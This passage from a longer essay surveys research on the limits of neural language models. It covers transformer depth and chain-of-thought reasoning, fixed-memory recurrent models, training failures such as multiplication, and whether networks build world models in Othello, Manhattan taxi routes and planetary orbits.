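A transformer generates each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers once. Each layer can combine information at each position with information from all the positions before it. A longer prompt adds positions but no layers, so the number of operations that can build on one another stays the same.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows that a circuit of simple gates can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers have limited precision. Each gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on, and the circuit can grow wider as the text gets longer, but not deeper. Circuits like these can count and take majority votes. But if certain standard, unproven conjectures in complexity theory are true, they can't solve every system of linear equations or check whether a sentence fits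 an arbitrary grammar, so neither can these transformers.

The limit arises because a transformer works on every position of a training text at once. This also made transformers easy to scale, since developers can spread the work over many chips. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design has similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

In one example task, five different cups stand in a row. Each token of the text rearranges them in one of 60 allowed ways, and the network must name the final arrangement, which is also one of 60. Order matters, because the same two moves in the opposite order usually give a different result. If each token instead turned a dial with 60 positions by some amount, order wouldn't matter, and a network could add up all the turns at once.

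He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the mathematical equivalents of both tasks. Four-layer networks handled the dial perfectly at 128 turns, but the number of cup moves a network could follow depended on its depth.

| Layers | Accuracy on the cups, answering at once | Moves followed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Collapses at 16 moves | About 8 |
| 4 | Collapses at 64 moves | About 30 |
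| 8 | Still 88.6% at 64 moves | About 110 |

The networks received the correct arrangement after every move during training, so lack of feedback can't explain the collapse. The last figure in the table may be too low because the longest inputs had 128 moves.

The theorem applies only to long enough inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how long that is. On some tasks, a network can save layers by combining neighbouring steps. Each pair of cup rearrangements is equivalent to a single rearrangement, so eight can be combined into four, then two, then one, in three rounds. With this method, a 32-layer transformer could handle up to 107 tokens on tasks like the cups, and an 80-layer one, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, could handle 440,000. These figures imply about four extra layers for each doubling of the length. Width is a poor substitute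 for depth, because it would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the length.

So the depth limit hardly matters in a large model when a task has this shortcut. It is a more serious obstacle when each step depends on the result of the one before and nobody knows how to combine steps in advance.

The limit could also affect the loss. During pretraining, a transformer predicts each token in a single pass. If a text gives the result of a long calculation without the working, perhaps no transformer of fixed depth can predict that result well. The extra loss would be part of the irreducible term in a scaling law, though such tokens are probably too rare to add much to it.

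### How written steps lift the limit

A model that writes out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, reads each new token back in as input. Each token adds another full pass through the layers, which can build on the results of earlier passes. In the game with cups, a network that writes down the arrangement after every move only has to apply one move at a time. Trained this way, the small transformers gave the right answer at every length up to 128 moves.

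The content of the steps matters as well as their number. When He and colleagues replaced the finished steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Filler gives the network extra positions to process in parallel, but none of them holds a result that a later pass can use.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a model's gain depends on the number of steps it can write for an input of n tokens.

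| Written steps | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can do |
| About log n | Little more, and no known problem where it helps |
| About n | Follow any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps. The depth limit therefore restricts transformers that must answer at once, but not those that can write for as long as they need.

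A solution can still take too many steps to be useful. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a method for checking whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. It takes about n² steps for an input of n tokens, or roughly a million tokens for a street map that takes 1,000 tokens to describe. Their proofs also use a slightly modified transformer with parameters chosen for the purpose, so they don't show that training would find the method.

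Experiments with real language models also show that answering without intermediate steps is much harder. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 6-billion-parameter model whose score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer this way. It also describes tests of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, in which each extra operation in a chain cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

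More recent models that were trained to reason in writing depend on it even more. He's team explained the game with cups in ordinary language to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. With written reasoning, the model solved 62% of four-move problems and 29% of eight-move problems. Without it, neither this model nor the smaller ones in the family scored above 3%. The models did equally badly on the dial, which a four-layer transformer can learn to solve in one pass, so the depth limit doesn't explain their low scores. They had probably never learned to do either task without writing.

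Replacing Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler lowered its score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 82 percentage points for the 2024 questions and 69 for the 2025 questions. On MATH-500, an easier collection, the same change lowered four models' scores by 52 to 60 points, though they still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made almost no difference, since the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. These drops may somewhat overstate how much the reasoning contributes, because a model trained to reason first may perform poorly when filler replaces its reasoning.

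### What a fixed memory can hold

Recurrent networks avoid the depth limit in a different way. An LSTM, the best-known older recurrent design, reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers called its state. Each update builds on the previous one, so the chain of operations grows with the text. A recurrent network could follow the cups by keeping their current arrangement in its state.

Its weakness is its fixed-size state. Newer designs such as Mamba, a state-space model, share this feature, which makes them efficient to run on long texts. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) examined how a fixed-size state limits a model, using the simple task of repeating a text word for word.

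A random text of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V contains L × log₂ V bits. A state of b bits can take only 2ᵇ different values, so it can't distinguish more than 2ᵇ texts. For random text, this gives

chance of a perfect copy < 2ᵇ / Vᴸ

Suppose the state consists of 1,000 32-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains 15.6 bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 tokens. Beyond that, every extra token divides the best possible chance of a perfect copy by 50,000. More training can't help, and extra parameters help only if they enlarge the state.

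Ordinary text takes less room because much of it is predictable. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token needs on average only 2.9 bits to record each next token, so the same state could in principle hold about 11,000 tokens of text that the model predicts this well. Jelassi and colleagues found signs of this in trained models. When they shuffled the words in natural passages, which made the passages harder to compress, Mamba's copying worsened more than the transformers' did.

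A transformer keeps a separate record for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. It can copy text by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and repeating what came next, much as an induction head does. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings this way even when they are exponentially longer than the network is wide.

Their experiments suggest that memory size is only part of the problem. They trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they could train, never learned to copy strings of that length, though it could learn shorter ones. Yet 300 random letters contain only about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers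 of 32 bits each. The LSTM probably had enough memory, so its failure looks like a problem with training.

The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers compared Mamba with the Pythia transformers, which were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size. But the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, was better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, at finding a phone number in a list of 70 or more names. The average loss did not reveal this weakness, because ordinary text seldom requires a model to recall an arbitrary detail from far back.

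The result depends on when the question comes. A related test required the network to find a short sequence in a string and continue it. When the sequence came before the string, Mamba could remember it and ignore everything that didn't match, and it did as well as the best transformer. Jelassi and colleagues also cite a task in which the network must track one small piece of information over a long text. LSTMs learn this task easily, but transformers fail at it on unfamiliar inputs.

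### Solutions that training misses

The cup experiments also include a failure that the depth limit can't explain. He et al. trained networks to write down only some of the arrangements, so the networks had to apply several moves between written steps. All of them scored no better than guessing. But four-layer networks had followed about 30 moves in a single pass when they got feedback after each one, so they should be able to apply two moves at once. Training therefore failed to find a solution that almost certainly existed.

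The best-studied example is multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got only about 1% of new products right, even after 60 passes through the examples. A 12-layer network did no better. About 81% of the individual digits were correct, so a typical answer had one or two mistakes.

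To see where the mistakes come from, write the digits of each number from right to left as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … . Digit k of the answer then comes from a running sum:

sₖ = (the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

The digit is the remainder when sₖ is divided by 10, and the next carry is sₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34:

| Digit | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
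|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Multiplying two-digit numbers never requires adding more than two products of digits in a column, but with four-digit numbers, the fourth digit of the answer from the right needs four products and a carry that depends on six others. The network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. Its loss on the other four levelled off and stayed there. When the researchers changed one digit of the question at a time, the network's middle answer digits didn't respond to some of the digits they depend on.

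The two-layer design could represent the solution, because the same design learned it when Bai and colleagues changed the training. They first included the written working in the examples, then removed a few tokens of it at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The resulting network got every test product right without writing out any working. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at various positions in the text, and its second layer collected those needed for each digit of the answer.

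A second repair used no written working. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for keeping the correct running sum in its second layer:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average squared error in the running sum)

λ is the weight of the extra term. Adding this term raised accuracy to 99%. The fix works only for multiplication, and anyone who adds such a term must already know which intermediate result the network needs.

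The size comparison is less conclusive. Bai and colleagues write that scaling does not help, but they tried only one larger network, and they cite an earlier study in which a 2-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95%. That model may have been trained differently, but its score shows that not all transformers are limited to 1%.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) attributes the trouble to the way people write numbers. It argues that the products needed to compute a digit are far apart only because the text puts all the digits in a single line. If the digits are arranged in a grid, as in long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Changing how the data is presented can therefore remove what looks like a limit of the architecture, although this network was designed for multiplication and a language model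 has to read whatever people have written.

Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to any one task. The signal that adjusts the parameters travels backwards through every layer. If each of 100 layers weakened it by 10%, less than 0.003% would reach the first layer, and if each strengthened it by 10%, it would grow almost 14,000-fold. Very deep networks became practical only after researchers found ways to keep the signal steady, such as connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Training also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns this signal into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent works poorly on large transformers, and developers mostly use methods that adapt the step size for each parameter.

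Other settings, such as the learning rate, have to change as the model grows. Searching for the best values at full size would cost too much, so developers need reliable rules for setting them based on smaller models. Programming errors can also become worse with scale. For example, if a bug leaks a trace of the next token into the model's input, a small model may be unable to use it. A larger model may learn to rely on the leak, and then fail when it generates text because the next token doesn't exist yet.

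Any of these faults can look like a limit of the architecture, as the poorly chosen weight decay did in Kim's experiments. This may partly explain why the benefits of scale were not obvious earlier. Making a network bigger was always easy to try, but it improved results only once the rest of the training process worked at the larger size.

### Whether recurrent networks would have worked too

Gwern thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked as well, given enough compute. He suggested in a footnote that transformers may matter because they train efficiently on current hardware, rather than because they add a new capability. On this view, recurrent networks fell short only in training efficiency, because their step-by-step updates make it hard to spread the work over many chips.

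In their 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size. After roughly the first hundred tokens, though, more context stopped improving the LSTMs' predictions but kept improving the transformers'. Adding parameters lowered the LSTMs' loss but did not remove this difference.

Designs can also differ in how quickly they improve as compute grows. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. Even a small difference in the rate of improvement can eventually make the slower design too expensive to scale up, although it never stops improving. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 with one design and −0.04 with another, from the same starting point.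 After a millionfold increase in compute for the faster design, the slower one needs about 30 times as much compute to match it. After a billionfold increase, it needs almost 180 times as much.

Newer recurrent designs have done much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. For the same training compute, xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss. The compute needed to run it also grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for standard attention it grows with the square of the length. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the researchers, co-invented the original LSTM, so a comparison by an independent team would be valuable.

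This supports Gwern's claim about loss, although the recurrent architecture had to be redesigned, and it doesn't show that the LSTMs of 2020 would have reached a similar loss. It gives weaker support to the claim that a recurrent GPT-3 would have had the same abilities. In-context learning, which impressed Gwern most about GPT-3, requires a model to look back at the examples in its prompt. Mamba was much worse than Pythia at looking things up, even though it had a lower perplexity. A recurrent GPT-3 might therefore have had a similar loss but less surprising abilities.

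Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrid designs, which add some form of attention to a recurrent network. The recurrent part can process the text with little computation, while the attention retrieves exact details. They compare such a model to a human translator, who cannot memorise a novel but can translate one by looking back at the page.

Merrill and Sabharwal's tradeoff suggests that if developers make a recurrent network easier to train by processing all its tokens in parallel, the network will have depth limits like a transformer's. It would then also need to write out its steps on long calculations.

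### Whether abstraction needs a new design

Abstraction is harder to test than copying or multiplication because people disagree about what counts as abstraction. One reasonable sign is applying a rule to cases unlike the training examples, which Marcus doubts neural networks can do reliably. In the copying experiments, which are a small test of this, a transformer trained on strings of at most 50 tokens copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly, while the LSTM and Mamba failed on strings slightly longer than those in training.

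The successful transformer handled position in a way chosen to suit the task. In some of its attention heads, each token could attend only to its nearest neighbours, and in others it could attend to the whole text but with no information about distance. Transformers with RoPE, a common method of encoding position, did much worse on long strings. So a transformer can learn a rule that extends far beyond its examples, but this may depend on a design detail that hardly matters for short strings.

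ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures abstraction more directly. The solver has to work out the rule behind each unfamiliar puzzle. Gwern suggested in 2020 that something like the original puzzles, designed by the AI researcher François Chollet, could measure the flexibility that standard language tests had missed in GPT-3. By 2026, models had almost mastered that first version, and the foundation measured a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

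The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when run with different software, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its context.

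Developers train these systems with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the models write long chains of reasoning before they act, so the models' scores can't show that next-token training alone leads to abstraction. The difference between Astra's two scores, which came from the same model, also shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model.

The results make it harder to argue that no system built on a pretrained language model is capable of abstraction. They are weaker evidence about the transformer itself, because companies don't publish their designs in full, and the newest models may differ from the original transformer in important ways. These models also write out their reasoning, so Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on a single pass doesn't apply to them, even if they have the same layers as a model that answers at once.

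## Whether models stop at surface patterns in text

The last of Gwern's four doubts was that a network might learn nothing deep even with enough text, enough parameters and a suitable design. It would lower its loss only by learning more facts, names and phrases, without forming a model of what the text describes, much as the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment learned small talk but nothing about bears.

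The loss would fall whether a network learned only surface patterns or also built an internal model of what the text describes, so researchers have looked for other evidence. They have measured how well a program can predict text just by counting word sequences. They have also looked inside networks trained on games, taxi rides and planetary orbits, where they know exactly what an internal model should contain.

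### How far counting goes

An n-gram model estimates probabilities by dividing one count by another. To estimate the chance that "of" follows "born in the town", it divides the number of times "born in the town of" occurs in its text by the number of times "born in the town" does. Longer contexts give better predictions, but most of them never occur in the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token contexts, and a collection of 5 trillion tokens can contain at most one in 60 billion of them. Most of the missing contexts are nonsense, but many are ordinary phrases, and the model has no counts from which to predict what follows them.

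In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens so that a program could count phrases of any length. The index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. The program finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from their positions in the list. To predict a token, it finds the longest stretch of text leading up to that token that also appears in the collection, then counts which tokens came next.

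In a test with a smaller collection of 360 billion tokens, which excluded documents that overlapped with the test text, the method gave more than half of the probability to the correct next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary 5-gram model. When it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. But for half of the positions, the longest match was six tokens or fewer.

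The program was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as "College" after "Trinity". It was poor at facts, such as the first word of a name that the text had not yet mentioned. When the researchers used it to help a neural network write, it sometimes chose completely irrelevant tokens and sent the text off course. It also gave many tokens zero probability, which made its loss infinite whenever one of them occurred, so the researchers measured perplexity only after mixing its probabilities with a neural network's.

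| Network | Text used for counting | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with counting | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 360 billion tokens | 22.82 | 13.71 | 0.51 |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 360 billion | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 360 billion | 4.59 | 4.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 4.59 | 3.96 | 0.15 |

GPT-J had trained on the same collection that the program searched, so it had not absorbed all the literal phrasing in that text. Even a network with 70 billion parameters could lower its loss by 0.15 nats just by looking up old phrases. This supports the first half of the worry, that surface patterns alone could keep the loss falling for a long time, but leaves open whether networks also learn anything else.

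### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence that models learn more than surface patterns comes from Othello, a board game in which each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which depend on all the moves so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the data did not include the rules or specify which squares were neighbours.

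The network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another network on the rest. Its error rate on games that included the missing opening was 0.02%.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a network to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. A simple probe, which can only take weighted sums of those numbers, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one more layer got only 1.7% wrong. A powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried it on an untrained network, where it got over 25% wrong.

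A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that simple probes could recover the board if they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. The first team's simple probe had failed because it used colour labels. Black discs belong to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a weighted sum that identifies the player's own discs can't also identify black ones.

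A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers during a calculation until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They did this in several successive layers so that later ones couldn't undo the change. They then compared the network's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves the network chose and legal ones it missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which a memorised sequence of moves can't explain.

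*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later used similar sets of games and also concluded that language models can learn the structure of the game. But Krakauer and colleagues call the causal evidence weak, and cite a study that described the network's board as a large "bag of heuristics", a collection of many narrow rules. The editing results seem stronger than they suggest, at least for the network trained on random games, because changing the board alone changed which moves the network chose. But editing the board after the network has worked it out doesn't show how the network did so, and it may well have used many narrow rules.

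### Arithmetic by partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) uses the same description, concluding that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. For example, one neuron responds to problems whose answer is between 4 and 6, and makes the tokens "5", "05" and "005" more likely. A neuron like this can't add, but many rough rules together can narrow the answer down to a single number.

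Three rules are enough to work out 47 + 38. A number in the forties plus one in the thirties gives between 70 and 88. A number that rounds to 50 plus one that rounds to 40 gives between 80 and 98. A number ending in 7 plus one ending in 8 gives an answer ending in 5. Only 85 fits all three. Each rule also applies to a hundred sums, so a network that learned them could correctly answer sums it had never seen.

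The same three kinds of rule are not enough to solve 47 + 34. The first two both give a range of 70 to 88, and the third gives a last digit of 1, which leaves both 71 and 81. Without more rules to choose between these, the network could be wrong by ten.

Gwern and Marcus disagreed about whether a network learns to add or memorises sums and fills in the gaps. A third possibility is that it learns partial rules. These take much less space than a table of memorised sums and work on unfamiliar ones, but unlike the method taught in school, they don't work for numbers of every length. If such rules take up little enough space, training may never lead a network to learn the general method.

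### A taxi without a map, or one that loses its place

A network can reliably choose legal moves in a game without having learned much about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000. A program that chooses a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are almost never full.

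To show the same problem in a real network, they trained three transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, each ride written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first network trained on the shortest routes, the second on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and the third on random wandering. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

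The team then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same corner as equivalent. If two taxis have reached the same corner and have the same destination, any onward route open to one is open to the other. The network trained on random rides failed to reflect this in half of the situations tested, and the other two failed in at least 90%. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-ride network's directions included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a much more accurate map, so a few random errors couldn't explain the result.

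Forcing the taxi off its chosen route at 10% of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 6% for the network trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

*World Modeling in Transformers*, a reply by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas published in September 2026, reaches a different conclusion about the network trained on random rides. The researchers could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to move the taxi to a different corner, the network's next turn was usually right for the new corner. The network also had a rough internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they switched that signal off, the turns remained legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

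The researchers attribute the failures to the network losing track of its current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the network may confuse it with another. Training rides typically began about 9 moves from the destination, but the test rides that produced the strange map began a median of 32 moves away. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of those test rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

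They also found a problem with the test of equivalent routes. In all 146 pairs they examined, the network had placed both taxis at the correct corner, but 94 of the pairs failed the test. Failures were much more common when the destination was farther away, so the test partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is.

The reply rescues only one of the three networks.

| Rides used for training | Valid journeys, 10% of turns forced | Valid journeys, 75% forced | Intersections identified | Streets identified |
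|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 6% | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 4% | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random | 100% | 51% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The journey figures are from Vafa and colleagues, who forced the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The last two columns are from Beckmann and colleagues. Vafa's probe found the right intersection more than 90% of the time in every network. This result and Beckmann's can both be true because they measure different things. Vafa's figure is an average over positions in rides, so busy intersections can dominate it. Beckmann's is the share of intersections that the method could identify at least 90% of the time.

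The two networks that did worst were trained on more direct routes than the network trained on random rides. A network trained only on the shortest routes gets few examples of what happens after a wrong turn. The random rides also provided more text, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest routes. The amount of text probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rides with altered street lengths supplied 1.7 billion tokens and produced a map just as poor. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed them, though the championship set had far fewer games.

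Better training methods may help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In Beckmann's comparison of two networks of the same size, this method raised the share of streets identified from 82% to 95%. The 2025 study also found that more layers helped greatly, which makes sense for a task that requires tracking a position.

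### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Planetary orbits are an even clearer example of the difference between accurate prediction and understanding. Kepler could predict where a planet would go by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton later explained the ellipse with a force that also governs falling apples and tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples of the force on a planet. If the transformer had already been using Newton's law, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly. Its predictions were badly wrong, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed with the set of solar systems tested.

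In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure partly to how the data represented space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more similar than those of distant ones, and it never fully learned the intervals' order. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances that the law of gravity requires.

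Liu's team used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added some noise during training to make the network more robust. Then they varied how many past positions the network could see. With only two, it has enough to use Newton's law, which for a short time step Δt gives approximately

next position = 2 × current − previous − GM Δt² × current / (distance from the sun)³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull (the constant GM sets its strength). A simple probe recovered the force from the network that saw two positions with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. For a network that saw 100 positions, the R² was only about 0.9. That network instead represented the dimensions of the ellipse, with an R² of 0.998.

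The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because it was less affected by noise. If each position has an independent error, extending a straight line through two positions more than doubles that error, while fitting a curve to 100 positions averages most of it out. Lowering the loss therefore favored ellipses over the more general law of force. Nothing in the training data favored the law of force, because every example was an orbit and the network never had to predict anything else.

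These experiments weaken Gwern's argument that a low enough loss requires understanding, because several kinds of knowledge may predict the training data equally well. But they don't show that a language model will miss the laws behind its text. Liu's network predicted numbers instead of tokens, and the researchers had to know about the force to look for it. An ellipse is also more than a surface pattern, since it describes something true about the planet's path.

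### When a shortcut removes the lesson

In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan described a path-finding task in which next-token training itself encourages a shortcut. The task uses a graph shaped like a wheel with a hub and five spokes but no rim. Each spoke is a chain of five numbered points. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the hub and the point at the end of one spoke. The network must write out the route from the hub to that point.

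A person would find the correct spoke by working back from the end of the route to the hub. During training, however, the network is given the correct earlier points of the route when it predicts each later one. Once it has the first point, it can find the next by looking for that number in the list and copying the number connected to it, much as an induction head does. It can get four of the five points right this way without using the route's endpoint.

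Only the first point requires planning. A network that guesses it at random has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on that point and zero on the others, for an average of 0.32. It gets 84% of the points right but only 20% of the routes when it has to write them unaided, because it picks the wrong spoke four times out of five.

The shortcut also makes the plan harder to learn. Without it, the later points would be a series of easier exercises, since finding the second-to-last point takes one step back from the end, the point before that takes two, and so on. But once the network can copy those points from the list, they no longer produce error to learn from. Finding the first point is then like the parity task, where getting only some of the steps right doesn't reduce the error. The networks that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained did no better than guessing the spoke.

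Changing the training repaired the failure. One change was to write the route backwards, from the end to the hub, so that each step needed only one lookup. Another was to hide the earlier points during training, which made copying impossible and worked on some of the wheels tested. The same kind of network could therefore learn the task. It had failed because of the combination of the order of the tokens and the help it got from seeing correct answers.

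It isn't clear how often ordinary text leads models to stop at surface patterns. Someone writing a proof or a detective story may plan the ending first, even though it comes last in the text. A network trained on the finished text can learn to predict many of the later sentences from the earlier ones without learning how the writer found the opening step. Notes, drafts and worked solutions contain more of that planning, but people publish them less often.

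### Skills far down the list

Even if a network never gets stuck, it may take far too long to learn the skills people want. It learns frequent and useful regularities first, and ordinary web text is full of celebrity gossip, forum habits and advertising, with very little difficult mathematics. Learning the details of those more common subjects also lowers the average loss more than learning mathematics does.

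Suppose a reasoning step appears once in every 10 billion tokens and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The network would have to read 10 trillion tokens. If a developer selects text in which the step appears once in every 10 million tokens, the same network could learn it from 10 billion tokens, a thousandth as many.

At first, almost any improvement in predicting web text also makes a model better at mathematics, because both require English and simple arithmetic. Later, the model can keep getting better at imitating forum posts with hardly any effect on its proofs.

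How hard a skill is for people has little to do with its place on this list. Mathematical writing is often easier to predict than a stranger's blog, because its conclusions follow from what came before and its wording is conventional. Models have trouble learning it because there is so little of it. This fits Patel and Han's finding that better text accounts for more of the progress in small models than better designs do, and Gu's finding that a small model learned a rare kind of fact once such facts made up more of the training data.

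The results from the taxi networks are a reason to select training text carefully. A developer who keeps only examples of expert work may remove the mistakes and unusual situations from which a network could learn how the subject works. A collection of perfect proofs, for example, might have the same defect as the collection of shortest routes.

### Alternatives or stages

The taxi network trained on random rides learned surface patterns first and then moved beyond them. Beckmann and colleagues examined copies of a smaller version saved during training. It first learned which turns were legal and roughly which way the destination lay, and it grouped together corners with the same legal turns. Later it learned to tell the corners within each group apart. The transformers that learned to count single tokens, then pairs, then longer sequences also went from cruder predictors to better ones.

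Vafa's team may have tested the Othello network partway through a similar process. In their 2025 tests, the network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The team took this as evidence against an internal model of the board. Beckmann's results suggest that a network can group boards this way and still have such a model. They also suggest that the grouping may even make the network more reliable, because a network that confuses two boards will still choose a legal move if both allow the same moves.

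But a shortcut can be a stage in learning only if it leaves errors for further training to correct. On random rides, the taxi often ended up in places where a rough rule gave the wrong turn, so a network with a map had a lower loss. On shortest routes, rough rules were nearly always enough. In the path-finding task, the shortcut left an error on the first point but removed the easier steps that would have helped the network correct it. The same network can therefore move from surface to deeper learning on one collection of text but stop at surface patterns on another.

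Web text probably contains both situations. People describe common subjects in so many ways that a rule based on wording alone will often fail. For a rare subject, memorising a few standard phrases may be more efficient, as it was for Varma's networks when they were trained on few sums.

More parameters don't necessarily move a model beyond surface patterns. In Beckmann's comparison, a much smaller network trained on random rides kept to the streets on 96.7% of test rides, compared with 91.5% for the large one, although their maps were of similar quality. The choice of training rides mattered far more than size.

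To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which the shortcut and the deeper method give different answers. Such cases are too rare to affect the average loss, so they have to be tested separately. Researchers could use sums like 47 + 34, where rough rules leave two possible answers, and track the errors through training and across model sizes. If the errors eventually disappear without a change in the kind of training text, the partial rules were a stage. If the errors persist while the loss falls, but a modest number of extra examples of this kind removes them, the network was able to learn the method but its training text had not required it. Researchers would also have to look inside the network, as Beckmann's team did, because a network that has learned the method but applies it unreliably will make mistakes too.

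## Whether pretraining loss at the leading laboratories has flattened

Outside researchers can't train the largest commercial models or examine the insides of them, as they could with the taxi and orbit networks, and for years the leading laboratories kept even the pretraining loss of those models secret. So when people began to claim in late 2024 that scaling had stopped working, both sides had to argue from how good the finished products seemed.

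### The case that scaling was over

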